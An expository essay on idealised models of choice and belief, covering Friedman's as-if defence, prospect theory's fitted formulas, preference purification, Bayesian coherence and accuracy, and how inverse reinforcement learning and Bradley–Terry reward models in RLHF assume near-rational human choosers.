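Savage answered Allais by defending expected utility theory as a standard for choosing well. His co-author Milton Friedman thought the theory also worked as a description, and his argument for this covers unrealistic models of every kind. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, Friedman (1953) argued that the only relevant test of a theory is whether its predictions agree with experience, so false assumptions do no harm if the predictions hold. According to a later collection of papers on the essay, also called *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, it is the most cited and most controversial twentieth-century work on the methods of economics.

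### The billiard player

Friedman's best-known example, which he and Savage first used in their 1948 paper, is an expert billiard player. You could probably predict the player's shots very well by assuming that the player judges every angle exactly, knows the formulas for the best direction to hit each ball, and works them out instantly. No player does this, but Friedman trusted the predictions because a player who couldn't get much the same results some other way wouldn't be an expert.

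Economists judge a model of this kind, called an as-if model, by its predictions and make no claim that anyone carries out its calculations. Friedman suggested that leaves grow as if each one were trying to get as much sunlight as possible. This correctly implies that leaves are usually denser on the south side of a tree, even though leaves can't calculate. He thought firms similarly behave as if they knew all their costs and the demand for their products and calculated how to earn the most. Firms that happen to act this way, even from habit or by luck, prosper and expand, while the others lose money and tend to disappear.

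This argument lets economists ignore a lot of apparent counterevidence. If a businessman says that he sets prices by adding up his average costs, Friedman thought this no more tested the theory than asking people in their eighties why they have lived so long would test a theory of longevity. He also thought it "largely beside the point" for critics to show that an assumption was false unless they could offer a different theory that predicted better over as wide a range.

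Friedman accepted that every theory has a limited range. The formula for objects falling in a vacuum works for a heavy ball dropped from a roof but fails badly for a feather, although the air pressure is the same for both. We learn where the formula works by trying it, and he counted that knowledge as part of the theory.

The user of an as-if model therefore has no warning before it first fails. Suppose someone tilts the billiard table slightly. A player who really used the formulas could allow for the slope immediately, but one who relied on years of practice would probably miss for a while. To know which to expect, we need to know something about how the player plans shots, which Friedman said we could leave out.

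His argument also gives nobody a reason to obey the model. A leaf that grows in the shade has not made a mistake.

Expected utility theory predicts which gambles people choose, so the Allais choices contradict its predictions as well as its assumptions. A defender could still reply that no other theory predicted better, or that this one was meant for ordinary behaviour such as buying insurance.

### Prospect theory

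The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1979) took up both points in *Prospect Theory*, where they gave students and university staff a series of imaginary choices. They asked 95 Stanford students to imagine being unsure whether a policy against fire or theft was worth its price. The insurer then offers a version for half the premium. If the damage happens on an odd day of the month, you pay the other half and the insurer covers the loss. If it happens on an even day, you get your money back and bear the loss yourself. 80% of the students turned this down.

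Expected utility theory implies that anyone who is cautious about money should accept the half-price policy. Suppose you own $10,000, have a 10% risk of losing all of it, and have a utility for money equal to its square root. Without insurance, your expected utility is 0.9 × 100 = 90. You would pay up to $1,900 for full cover, since the remaining $8,100 also has a utility of 90. The half-price policy gives you a 5% chance of ending up with nothing, a 5% chance of $8,100 and a 90% chance of $9,050. Its expected utility is 0.05 × 0 + 0.05 × 90 + 0.9 × √9,050, or about 90.1, which is slightly better than the 90 from either full cover at $1,900 or no insurance.

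Kahneman and Tversky's replacement, prospect theory, still multiplies the value of each outcome by a weight and adds up the results. For a gamble that pays x with probability p, y with probability q and otherwise nothing, the basic formula is

V = w(p)v(x) + w(q)v(y)

Here v gives the value of a gain or loss measured from a reference point, usually what you have now, whereas utility in expected utility theory depends on your final wealth. Under v, each extra dollar won or lost matters less than the one before, and losses matter more than gains of the same size. The function w turns probabilities into decision weights, which are too high for small probabilities and too low for moderate and large ones.

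The 1979 paper described the shapes of these functions without giving formulas for them. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, fitted formulas to the choices of 25 graduate students, who each spent three hours choosing between gambles and sure amounts of money. The typical student's value function was

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25(−x)^0.88 for losses

The weighting function for gains was

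w(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61)

For a 50% chance of winning $100, the value of $100 is 100^0.88, or about 57.5, and the weight of the 50% chance is about 0.42. The gamble is therefore worth 0.42 × 57.5, or about 24.2. A sure $37 has about the same value, because 37^0.88 is about 24. This implies that the typical student would swap the gamble for $37, although the gamble pays $50 on average. The median student actually swapped it for $36.

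The same calculation for other chances of winning $100 gives these results.

| Chance of $100 | Average payoff | Cash value from the formulas | Median cash value observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5 | $10 | $14 |
| 25% | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| 50% | $50 | $37 | $36 |
| 75% | $75 | $53 | $52 |
| 95% | $95 | $77 | $78 |

The students overpaid for a small chance and underpaid for a large one, which no single attitude to risk would explain. The formulas fit impressively, but they came from these same students' choices, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful forecast of new choices. The formulas also fit less well for gambles that mix gains and losses. They imply that the typical student would need a possible gain of about $274 to accept an even chance of losing $100, but the median student asked for $202.

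Prospect theory also explains the Allais choices. In Kahneman and Tversky's version, 82% of 72 people preferred 2,400 Israeli pounds for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The second choice removes a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options, leaving a 34% chance of 2,400 and a 33% chance of 2,500, and 83% preferred the 2,500. On the 1992 weighting curve, the sure option's weight falls from 1 to 0.34, a loss of 0.66, while the gamble loses only 0.51, the weight of a 66% chance. Expected utility theory would subtract 0.66 from both.

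This was a serious rival by Friedman's test, at least for simple gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that expected utility still has wide support as a norm, but that researchers no longer generally regard it as an adequate description of how people choose.

### Why one theory could not do both jobs

Kahneman and Tversky proposed prospect theory to describe how people choose, not to advise them. In 1979 they wrote that its departures from expected utility must lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences", which people would normally correct if they noticed them. Tversky and Kahneman (1986) argued in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* that no theory of choice can be both an adequate norm and an accurate description.

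Their argument depends on two rules that almost nobody disputes. Dominance requires you to choose an option that is better in some circumstances and at least as good in all others. Invariance requires you to make the same choice however someone describes the options. The argument does not depend on Allais's example, since many theorists had already given up the principle that the example violates.

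Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two decisions together. The first was between (A) a sure gain of $240 and (B) a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between (C) a sure loss of $750 and (D) a 75% chance of losing $1,000. 73% of people chose A and D, taking the sure gain and gambling on the loss, while only 3% chose B and C. Added together, the two pairs look like this.

| | 25% chance | 75% chance |
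|---|---|---|
| A and D | win $240 | lose $760 |
| B and C | win $250 | lose $750 |

B and C together leave people $10 better off than A and D whatever happens, and people who see the options combined this way always choose B and C. Those who had chosen A and D were very surprised to learn that they had picked the worse pair.

A theory that permits choosing A and D therefore fails as a norm, and one that forbids it misdescribes what most of these people chose. The conclusion follows if such choices are common enough that a good description has to include them, which an economist could dispute. People generally followed the axioms when they could see how the options compared, so expected utility might still describe choices where the comparison is easy.

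An economist might also expect money, experience or competition to remove the mistakes. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that each sometimes helps, but they wanted evidence in each case. Paying people hardly reduced several of the errors. Learning needs quick and accurate feedback, which managers and politicians often don't get. On competition, they cited a study of racetrack betting, where the stakes are real and many bettors are experts. Bettors underestimated the chance that the favourite would finish second or third, by enough for someone to make money betting against them. Friedman's argument from the survival of firms needs the same checking, because it works only where mistakes are costly and somebody else can profit from them.

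In 1992, however, Tversky and Kahneman changed how prospect theory calculates weights, partly because many theorists were reluctant to give up dominance. The new version was more orderly and more general, but they acknowledged that it could no longer explain why people violate dominance when the comparison is hard to see. Their 1986 argument had relied in part on describing those violations.

### Behavioural models as as-if models

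Moscati (2023), in *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too*, argues that the mechanisms in a range of such models are too demanding for real people to carry out, even unconsciously. Someone who literally followed prospect theory, for example, would have to raise 0.5 to the power of 0.61 and then do several more calculations at least as hard, even though the theory seems more realistic than expected utility because it draws on psychology. Moscati concludes that these are also as-if models, whatever their supporters say, and defends using them as such.

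If Moscati is right, prospect theory replaced one set of formulas with another that predicts people's choices better, without describing how they actually decide. This is still progress, and Friedman could have welcomed it. However, a defence of as-if models can also protect bad ones. Sugden (2023) finds some of economists' claims for the value of their models defensible, but thinks others support modelling strategies with little or no scientific value.

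Moscati's argument also affects how economists can use the difference between the two theories. If the weighting function is only a good summary of choices, there may be no separate mental process that distorts people's preferences. That would weaken the claim that people have sensible preferences which loss aversion and probability weighting then distort.

### What an error-free chooser would want

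In his 2017 Nobel lecture, the economist Richard Thaler said that economics needs two completely different types of theory, one normative and one descriptive. Małecka (2019), in *The normative decision theory in economics*, questions how economists defend the normative theory. If its axioms define what "rational" means, we can use them to decide which choices to call rational, but we would still need a reason why people ought to choose that way.

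Economists used to judge whether a policy made people better off by whether it gave them what they would choose. This test doesn't work if rearranging the options changes what people choose. In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein therefore treated a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. On this view, a person's "true" preferences are what they would want under those conditions. Philosophers and economists call the search for these preferences "preference purification", and researchers who use machines to infer preferences face a version of the same problem.

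In 2001 Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed a numerical method, intended for fields such as medicine, for correcting people's answers when they depart from expected utility. They used prospect theory to estimate the departures, removed them, and based their advice on the corrected answers.

We can try this on the 50% chance of $100, which the formulas value at $37. If the low weight on a 50% chance is a mistake, we should replace 0.42 with 0.50, which raises the gamble's value to $45. If it's also a mistake to value small gains along a curve, the gamble is worth $50. If someone offered the student $40 for the gamble, selling would be a good deal at the $37 implied by the student's own choices, but a bad one at either corrected value. We can't tell from the data which departures from the average payoff are errors and which are the student's tastes.

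In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object to the whole approach. They argue that it treats each person as a perfectly rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that interferes with acting on those preferences. Psychologists have not found such an agent, and economists who look for true preferences rarely explain what mental process would produce them.

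One of their examples is a cafeteria customer who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the display. With unlimited attention, knowledge and reasoning ability, this customer would know exactly how each will taste and affect their health, but may still feel more like eating cake when it is close. Reasoning well does not require a person's desires to stay the same when the display changes. Economists who hoped to find consistent preferences by imagining a perfect reasoner have therefore assumed that consistency if they expect the reasoner to have one fixed preference.

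The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied in the same year that economists can correct for mistakes without believing in an inner agent. They can treat a person's choices as evidence about what would benefit that person, and discount the evidence when they have reason to distrust it. In a later exchange with Sugden, Sunstein pointed out that many nudges help people get something they already clearly want, as satellite navigation does for a driver. He conceded that other cases are harder, because people may have no clear preference until the nudge gives them one.

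Another response is to stop expecting consistent preferences. In 2009, B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed that one option counts as better than another only if people never choose the other when both are available. They leave out choices where there is independent evidence of a mistake. This rule doesn't require an inner agent, but it often gives no ranking, as with cake and fruit in the cafeteria.

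These replies seem convincing where we can identify the mistake without using the axioms. The people who chose A and D wanted more money and had not added up the options, so we can say they went wrong without imagining a perfect version of them. The same goes for someone who misreads a label. The objection is much harder to answer when the only sign of a mistake is that the choices don't fit expected utility theory, as with Savage's first answers to Allais, which contained no ordinary error.

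### Judging a rule by where it works

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer denies that departures from the axioms are mistakes. He judges a decision rule by how well it works in the environment where people use it, a standard he calls ecological rationality. A rule that ignores most of the available information can still meet this standard if the ignored information would not have helped.

The idea of learning from what works is much older than Gigerenzer's standard. Jallais, Pradier and Teira show in *Facts, Norms and Expected Utility Functions* that Daniel Bernoulli recommended maximising expected utility in the 1730s partly because he thought it captured what sensible merchants and insurers already did. The Marquis de Condorcet disagreed about what they did, and in 1784 he suggested finding out what risk of loss profitable insurers had accepted. Gigerenzer also judges a rule by its success,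 but he asks which features of the surroundings made it succeed.

One of his favourite examples is the rule of dividing your savings equally among the available funds. The main alternative, which won the economist Harry Markowitz a Nobel prize, uses past returns to estimate how each fund will behave and then calculates the best mixture. In 2009, Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal tested 14 optimising methods on seven sets of financial data and found that none was consistently better than equal division. They estimated that with 25 assets, the standard optimising method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to outperform equal division.

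A small example shows why this can happen. Suppose two funds have the same average return and their ups and downs are unrelated. Each has a variance of 1, where variance measures how much the returns fluctuate. The safest mixture is half of each, with a variance of 0.5² × 1 + 0.5² × 1 = 0.5. An investor with a short run of data might wrongly estimate the variances as 0.5 and 2. The optimising formula would then put 80% in the first fund and 20% in the second, giving a true variance of 0.8² × 1 + 0.2² × 1 = 0.68, which is higher than if the investor had ignored the data and split the money equally.

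If the second fund's true variance is instead 9, equal division gives a variance of 2.5, while the best mixture, 90% and 10%, gives 0.9. Even an investor whose poor estimates lead to an 80–20 split gets 1.0. The simple rule is clearly worse here because the funds differ so much that rough estimates are good enough.

Equal division is also a rule people can follow, which is an advantage over many psychological models. But the example still relies on an idealised standard. We judged one portfolio better than another because it had less variance for the same average return, and that measure comes from Markowitz's theory. An investor also has to judge which of the two environments they are in before choosing a rule, and with only a few years of returns, that may be as hard as estimating the variances.

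## Bayesian rules of belief as idealised models

Bayesians hold that a rational person's degrees of belief, or credences, obey the laws of probability. No actual person could fully obey these laws, because they require a credence of 1 in every logical truth, however long its proof.

The axioms of arithmetic settle every digit of pi, including those no computer has reached. To be coherent, anyone who is certain of those axioms must have a credence of 1 in the correct value of such a digit and 0 in the other nine. Most of us would give each of the ten possible values a credence of 0.1, which seems sensible. These credences add up to 1, but they are incoherent because the axioms rule out nine of the values.

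Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. It also means that you can never be more confident in a claim than in something it logically implies. Sometimes a violation is easy to correct, as when you are more confident that Sonya is an accountant and a political activist than that she is an accountant. But mathematicians were unsure of Fermat's Last Theorem for more than three centuries before Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. Roussos (2021), in *Normative Formal Epistemology as Modelling*, thinks it is plainly wrong to call them irrational for that.

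By the laws of probability, your beliefs about Sonya and the mathematicians' beliefs about Fermat's Last Theorem were both incoherent. A Bayesian who wants to criticise you but not the mathematicians has to explain how the two cases differ.

### Which assumptions are norms?

The philosopher Mark Colyvan argued in 2013 that many supposed norms of rationality are simplifications that make theorists' work easier. He compared them to treating a fluid as incompressible or ignoring the gravity of distant bodies. An engineer can treat water as incompressible without thinking that it ought to be, and a philosopher can likewise give an imaginary agent a credence in every possible claim without thinking that people ought to have an opinion about everything.

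Beck and Jahn (2021), in *Normative Models and Their Success*, use this distinction to sort the four axioms of expected utility theory. They think only transitivity can confidently be called a norm. Completeness is usually a simplification, since people may find two options impossible to compare, and it would be odd to have a reason to rank them anyway. Continuity assumes that preferences are implausibly fine-grained, and theorists adopt it because it gives them a smooth utility function. Independence is disputed. Even if nobody has a reason to obey it, it lets theorists compare the sizes of differences in utility, and that comparison decided whether the walker should take the umbrella.

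If this is right, theorists have to defend each axiom separately. For example, the threat of a money pump may give you a reason to have transitive preferences, but theorists assume a smooth utility function only for convenience.

In *Normative Modeling*, Titelbaum (2021) asks whether philosophers can model what people ought to think in the way that scientists model what happens. He says that any modelling effort has a framework, an interpretation and a domain of applicability. For a Bayesian, the framework is the mathematics of probability. The interpretation specifies what the numbers stand for, such as 0.6 for someone's confidence that it will rain. The domain is the range of cases where you can rely on the results. Titelbaum calls a model normative if it is meant to fit normative facts, such as the fact that believing a contradiction is irrational.

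Roussos thinks that a model is normative because of how people use it. An architect's drawing of a planned building becomes a standard when the builders start working from it, although the drawing itself hasn't changed. Similarly, economists use Savage's theory to predict behaviour, while philosophers use the same mathematics to judge it. Roussos also thinks that these models fit our considered judgements about what is rational, not the normative facts themselves. Like measurements in science, those judgements can be wrong, and we may have to discard some.

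On this account, logical omniscience comes from combining a norm with a simplification. The norm is that you should be at least as confident in what you know a claim implies as in the claim itself. The simplification is that the agent knows every implication. Bayesians adopt it because a model that specified which implications each person had noticed would be much more complicated. Together, the norm and the simplification imply that the agent is certain of every theorem. Nobody meant to recommend such certainty, and modellers call this kind of side effect an artefact.

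This explains how the Sonya and Fermat examples differ. You broke the norm itself, because you knew that an accountant who is also an activist is an accountant. But the mathematicians did not know that Fermat's theorem followed from their axioms, so they broke only the simplified version of the norm.

People who use a model need to know which of its results are artefacts. Roussos borrows the idea of a key, like the key on a map, for interpreting each feature. The key may have to be subtle, as in the case of completeness. Suppose you think rain is more likely than snow tomorrow, and snow is more likely than a power cut, but you have never compared rain with a power cut. Strictly speaking, you have violated transitivity. Some philosophers therefore use a weaker rule, which allows gaps in your opinions as long as you could fill them in coherently. Under this rule, you may have no view on rain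 and the power cut, but you cannot decide that the power cut is more likely. Read this way, the model describes a completed version of your beliefs. We should not rely much on its exact credences, because several sets of numbers might fit the comparisons you have made.

### When a counterexample counts

Philosophers often test a norm by looking for a case in which following it would be absurd. One such case is enough to refute a claim about all rational people. If Bayesians are making such claims, they must either call the mathematicians irrational or admit that the claims are false. The philosopher Rosanna Keefe accepts this risk of refutation in her work on vague language. According to Roussos, she wants readers to take every implication of her theory literally, so she cannot dismiss an awkward implication as an artefact.

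A model has a limited domain, and Roussos argues that a counterexample counts against it directly only if it falls inside that domain. A Bayesian can say that the model covers uncertainty about facts such as the weather, and that nobody should use it for uncertainty about mathematics. The Fermat example would still count indirectly if someone produced a rival model that handled the weather just as well and also handled mathematics. In an earlier thesis, *Policymaking under scientific uncertainty* (2020), Roussos went further and said that this view of philosophy rules out searching for counterexamples. The later position seems better, because searching for counterexamples is a good way to find where a model's domain ends.

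The Allais choices are harder for a modeller to set aside. They are simple gambles with known probabilities, which is what expected utility theory is for, so it would be strange to put them outside its domain. The modeller could instead say that independence was only ever a mathematical convenience, which would protect it from this kind of counterexample. But then people who choose Gambles 1 and 4 have done nothing wrong, Savage had no need to change his mind, and nobody can use the axiom to criticise anyone's choices.

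There is also a risk that modellers will shrink the domain whenever someone finds a problem. Roussos answers that they should state the domain in advance, though he expects disagreement about where its boundaries lie. A doctor who estimates the chance of a disease from three test results is uncertain about a fact, but may also be unsure of the arithmetic.

Sometimes we can check whether a conclusion depends on a simplification. In 1983 William Gehrlein used simulations to show that as the number of voters grows, majority votes become more likely to go in a circle, with X beating Y, Y beating Z, and Z beating X. This caused concern that democracy might be irrational, although such cycles are fairly rare in practice. Gehrlein had assumed that every possible ranking of the options was equally common among voters. Christian List later proved that if the rankings depart from this in a suitably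 systematic way, however slightly, the chance of a cycle approaches zero as the number of voters grows. Roussos would like philosophers to test Bayesian norms in the same way, but expects this to be difficult because the norms' assumptions are rarely numbers that philosophers can vary.

### How a false model can give good advice

The doctor's patients may also want to know why they should follow a model that describes them falsely. The same question arises for Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker's method for correcting people's answers. In their experiment, people ranked treatments that would certainly give them some extra years of life against treatments that might give them more years or kill them immediately. The researchers then used expected utility theory to work out how each person should have ranked the treatments. Beck and Jahn complain that the researchers offered little explanation of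 why the theory gives the right answer.

Beck and Jahn consider two explanations. The first is that a model works like an argument, with its assumptions as the premises. But some of those premises are false, and we have no reason to accept a conclusion just because it follows from a falsehood. They tentatively prefer the second, that a good model captures the pattern in judgements we are already sure of and extends it to cases where we are unsure. On this view, the assumptions don't have to be true or to be norms, because the advice gets its authority from the judgements we started with.

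Roussos objects that fitting the familiar cases is not enough to justify trusting the model in new ones. Suppose you are sure that an 80% chance of $10 is better than $4 for certain, and that a 30% chance of $10 is worse. A model in which utility equals the amount of money fits both judgements, and so does one in which utility is the square root of the amount. Now suppose you have to choose between a 50% chance of $10 and $4 for certain. In the first model, the gamble has an expected utility of 5 and the $4 has a utility of 4, so you should gamble. In the second, the values are about 1.6 and 2, so you should take the $4. You can't tell from your original judgements which model to follow.

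Scientists face the same problem, but they can often argue that a model has captured a stable mechanism. Roussos finds no similar argument in Beck and Jahn's account. On their view, even a machine learning model that nobody understood could be a successful normative model if it fitted enough of our judgements. Its advice might be good, but the model could not explain why. Roussos thinks that norms such as transitivity can explain this, because the modeller put them into the model on purpose.

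The philosopher Daniel Greco is less worried about having one model that works everywhere. In *Idealization in Epistemology* (2023), he contrasts ambitious modellers, who hope for a single accurate theory of belief, with modest modellers, who are content with a collection of partial ones. Suppose you see a jar that looks red, and a simple Bayesian model treats you as certain that it is red. If you then discover a red lamp above the jar, updating within that model cannot lower your certainty. A modest modeller would build a different model for this problem, in which you are certain only that the jar looks red, but could still use the first model for problems without a lamp.

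Greco concludes that "we're all ideal theorists", because every model of belief simplifies. Roussos (2024), in *Daniel Greco's Idealization in Epistemology*, replies that this argument relies on two meanings of "ideal". A model can be idealised because it leaves things out, or because it shows people reasoning as they should. Someone who wants to study failures of logic may accept many simplifications but cannot use a model in which everyone reasons perfectly, so pointing out that all models simplify does not address their concern.

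The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran east–west, that the nearby railway ran north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Greco models Lewis as having a single consistent set of beliefs, which varies with what we are trying to explain, although it is natural to say that Lewis's beliefs contradicted one another. Thorstad, in *Idealization in epistemology*, another review of the book, points out that many philosophers want to criticise people for having incoherent attitudes, which is hard to do if there is no fact about whether anyone's attitudes are coherent. Greco's modest approach to choosing models doesn't require denying that there is such a fact, and it seems better without that denial, since Lewis presumably did have something to correct.

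### Norms that nobody meets

Jennifer Carr defends the opposite view in *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, that full coherence is a genuine norm for people even though they fail to meet it. The usual objection is that "ought" implies "can", so nobody can be obliged to know every theorem.

Carr replies that what we "can" do depends on which limitations we take as given. For example, Kerry ought to return her library books by 6 p.m. But it is now 5:40 and she is an hour away, so she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true and rely on the library's rules, but the second also takes Kerry's location as given. Similarly, you ought never to forget any of your evidence, but if you do forget some, your credences ought to fit what you remember.

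Carr also argues that the less demanding standards are partly arbitrary. We excuse people for having limited memories and for being unable to prove difficult theorems, but not for overestimating their own driving or seeing causes in coincidences, although those failings are also widespread and hard to avoid. Carr finds no sharp line between the limitations we excuse and those we criticise, and suspects that convention or context decides. The standard of full coherence doesn't need such a line, because it makes no allowance for any limitation.

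This is a good reason to study the ideal, but it doesn't show that the mathematicians who were unsure about Fermat had failed at anything. Carr acknowledges that whether the norms for unlimited thinkers apply to us is a separate question, and answers that nothing prevents us from measuring ourselves against them. But we can also measure ourselves against standards that we have no reason to care about. The two sides are closer than they appear, since neither blames the mathematicians, though they disagree about whether being unsure was a failure that needed excusing.

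### Moving towards coherence

An ideal may be worth approaching even if nobody can meet it. Lyle Zynda gave the example of a machinist making a cylindrical part. No lathe can produce a perfect cylinder, but the specification is still useful because a nearly cylindrical part fits the machine better than one that is far from cylindrical. The same argument works for credences only if we can measure how incoherent they are and have a reason to think that less incoherence is better.

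Suppose your credence in a claim A is 0.5 and your credence in not-A is 0.6, as in the earlier rain example, where a small change to these credences improved the total Brier score whether or not it rained. Here is what happens if you change them in different ways.

| Credence in A | Credence in not-A | Total Brier score if A is true | Total Brier score if A is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
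| 0.475 | 0.575 | 0.606 | 0.406 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.605 | 0.405 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Moving only halfway towards 0.45 and 0.55 improves both scores, even though your credences are still incoherent. The credences in the last two rows are fully coherent, but adopting them is a gamble. If A is false, lowering only your credence in not-A makes your score worse, and becoming certain of A raises it from 0.41 to 2.

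Geometry shows why moving to the nearest coherent credences improves your Brier score whether or not A is true. Plot your credence in A on one axis and your credence in not-A on the other. The coherent pairs lie on the straight line from (1, 0), which represents A being true, to (0, 1), which represents A being false. Your Brier score is the squared distance from your point to the end that represents the truth. If your credences are (0.5, 0.6), the nearest coherent point is (0.45, 0.55), and the path to it meets the line at a right angle. By Pythagoras's theorem, your squared distance to either end is therefore the squared length of that path plus the squared distance from (0.45, 0.55) to the same end. If A is true, this is 0.005 + 0.605 = 0.61. Moving to (0.45, 0.55) lowers your score by 0.005 in either case.

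Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel proved a general version of this in 2017. If you move in a straight line from incoherent credences towards the nearest coherent ones, every step makes you less incoherent and more accurate, whatever the truth turns out to be. The result holds for the Brier score and a family of other scores, provided that you use the same score to find the nearest coherent credences. The main condition on the score is that someone with coherent credences always expects their own credences to score best.

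The guarantee applies only to a narrow range of changes. In the example, the only coherent credences in A that beat the original pair in both cases are between about 0.448 and 0.453. The result also doesn't show that a less incoherent person is generally more accurate than a more incoherent one. For example, the forecaster described earlier was coherent but predicted rain every day in a dry place.

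In the book *Unsettled Thoughts*, Staffel argues that moving towards coherence in the right way also leaves you less exposed to Dutch books, so your credences become better at both representing the world and guiding action. Konek describes this strategy in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* and thinks it needs only a small adjustment.

How incoherent a person's credences are depends partly on the measure. Suppose one person's credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1.2, while another person's add up to 1.1 for each of two unrelated claims. If we measure the total change needed to make their credences coherent, both people score 0.2. If we use squared distance, the first scores 0.02 and the second 0.01, because squaring gives more weight to large errors. Staffel (2015), in *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, compares several measures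 and prefers one based on Dutch book losses, together with a matching measure of distance.

### When closer is worse

If you cannot reach an ideal, the best available option may not be the one that most resembles it. Philosophers and economists call this the problem of the second best. Carr accepts the ideal as a norm but thinks this problem applies to beliefs.

Obeying more of the ideal rules can leave you worse off if you have already broken one. Under the usual Bayesian rule for learning, you update your existing credences on each new piece of evidence. Suppose someone starts out 99% confident in a conspiracy theory for no good reason, then sees evidence that is ten times as likely if the theory is false. The rule divides their odds of 99 to 1 by ten, which leaves them about 91% confident. They would do better to break the rule and ask what a sensible person would have concluded from the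 same evidence. If that person had started at 1%, they would now be at about 0.1%.

Carr's other example, from the philosopher Sinan Dogramaci, is a person who considers the basic axioms of arithmetic and immediately concludes that every positive whole number is the sum of four squares. This is true, and an ideal agent would be certain of it. But by ordinary standards, a person who concludes this without any proof is guessing, and was more reasonable before the guess, even though it moved them closer to the ideal.

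De Bona and Staffel's theorem still holds in cases like these, but it may be impossible to use. With A and not-A, you can find the safe direction by simple arithmetic, because you already know that exactly one of them is true. With the remote digit of pi, the only coherent credences for someone who is certain of the axioms are 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the rest. Moving slightly towards those credences would certainly improve your score, but you would have to know the digit to know which way to move. If you imitated the ideal agent's certainty by picking a digit at random, your total Brier score would be 2 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise. That averages 1.8, which is worse than the 0.9 you would get by keeping a credence of 0.1 in each digit.

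## Learning what people want by assuming they choose almost rationally

Programmers often struggle to write down what they want an AI system to do. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. Someone has to supply the reward function, which gives a number to each outcome. This is easy for chess, where a win can be 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, but much harder for scrambling an egg.

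In inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, a program observes how people behave and looks for a reward function that would explain their behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a case in which researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on those estimates improved route quality by 16–24%.

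Any method that infers what people want from their actions needs a theory of how wants lead to actions. The usual theory is that people are ideal agents who make random errors.

### Rational with random slips

If we assumed that people always chose the best option, a single slip could rule out the correct reward function. Most researchers therefore use the Boltzmann rule, named after a formula in physics:

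P(c) = exp(βU(c)) / (the sum of exp(βU) over all the options)

Here P(c) is the probability of choosing option c, U(c) is its expected utility, and exp(x) means e (about 2.718) to the power of x. The number β measures how reliably the person chooses well. Suppose a driver values the motorway at 2 and the back road at 1. With β at 0 the driver picks at random, with β at 1 the driver takes the motorway 73% of the time, and with β at 3 this rises to 95%.

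The rule can predict well. In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues applied a version of it to Pittsburgh taxi drivers and correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes set aside for testing.

Economists use the same formula but usually interpret it differently. They assume that the driver always takes the best route, but that the researcher can't observe everything that makes it best. When β is 1, the driver takes the back road 27% of the time. Those trips could be mistakes, or the driver could have had a good reason each time, and the formula fits both explanations equally well.

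### From comparisons to rewards

With two options and β set to 1, the Boltzmann rule becomes the Bradley–Terry model of 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

AI developers use this formula in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A reward model then learns to give each answer a score, r, so that the formula predicts people's picks. Finally, the developers train the language model to write answers that score highly.

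Suppose answer A has a reward of 2.0 and answer B has a reward of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and exp(−1.5) is about 0.223, so the probability that a person picks A is 1/1.223, or about 82%. The training penalty is −ln(0.82), or about 0.20, if the person picks A, and about 1.70 if they pick B. Training adjusts the rewards to reduce the total penalty. Rewards of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 82%, so the comparisons determine only the differences between rewards.

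The formula assumes that the people comparing answers have complete preferences, since it gives every answer a number and any two numbers can be compared. It also assumes a strong form of transitivity, which *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) sets out. If people choose A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, they must choose A over C at least as often as they make the more frequent of those two choices.

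Tversky's student broke this rule, and we can calculate what a Bradley–Terry model would make of those choices.

| Comparison | Student's choices | Best-fitting Bradley–Terry model |
|---|---|---|
| $5.00 gamble over $4.50 gamble | 70% | 48% |
| $4.50 gamble over $4.00 gamble | 60% | 38% |
| $5.00 gamble over $4.00 gamble | 15% | 37% |

The model ranks the $4.00 gamble first and the $5.00 gamble last, which contradicts the student's usual choice in the first two comparisons.

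Von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom is relevant when the developers train the language model to maximise its average reward. It isn't relevant to the comparisons, because nobody is comparing lotteries. The Boltzmann rule imposes a different condition with a similar name, independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which adding a new option doesn't change the odds between the existing ones. Suppose you are equally likely to drive or take a red bus, and the bus company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. The rule now gives each of the three options a probability of one third, although you would presumably still drive half the time.

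Developers also usually pool comparisons from many people, as if everyone shared one set of scores. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If people compare only A and B, A gets the higher score. If they compare all three pairs equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 70%, because everyone prefers B to C. B then gets the higher score, although most people prefer A to B. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) shows that standard training can override a majority in this way.

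### A bad habit recorded as a preference

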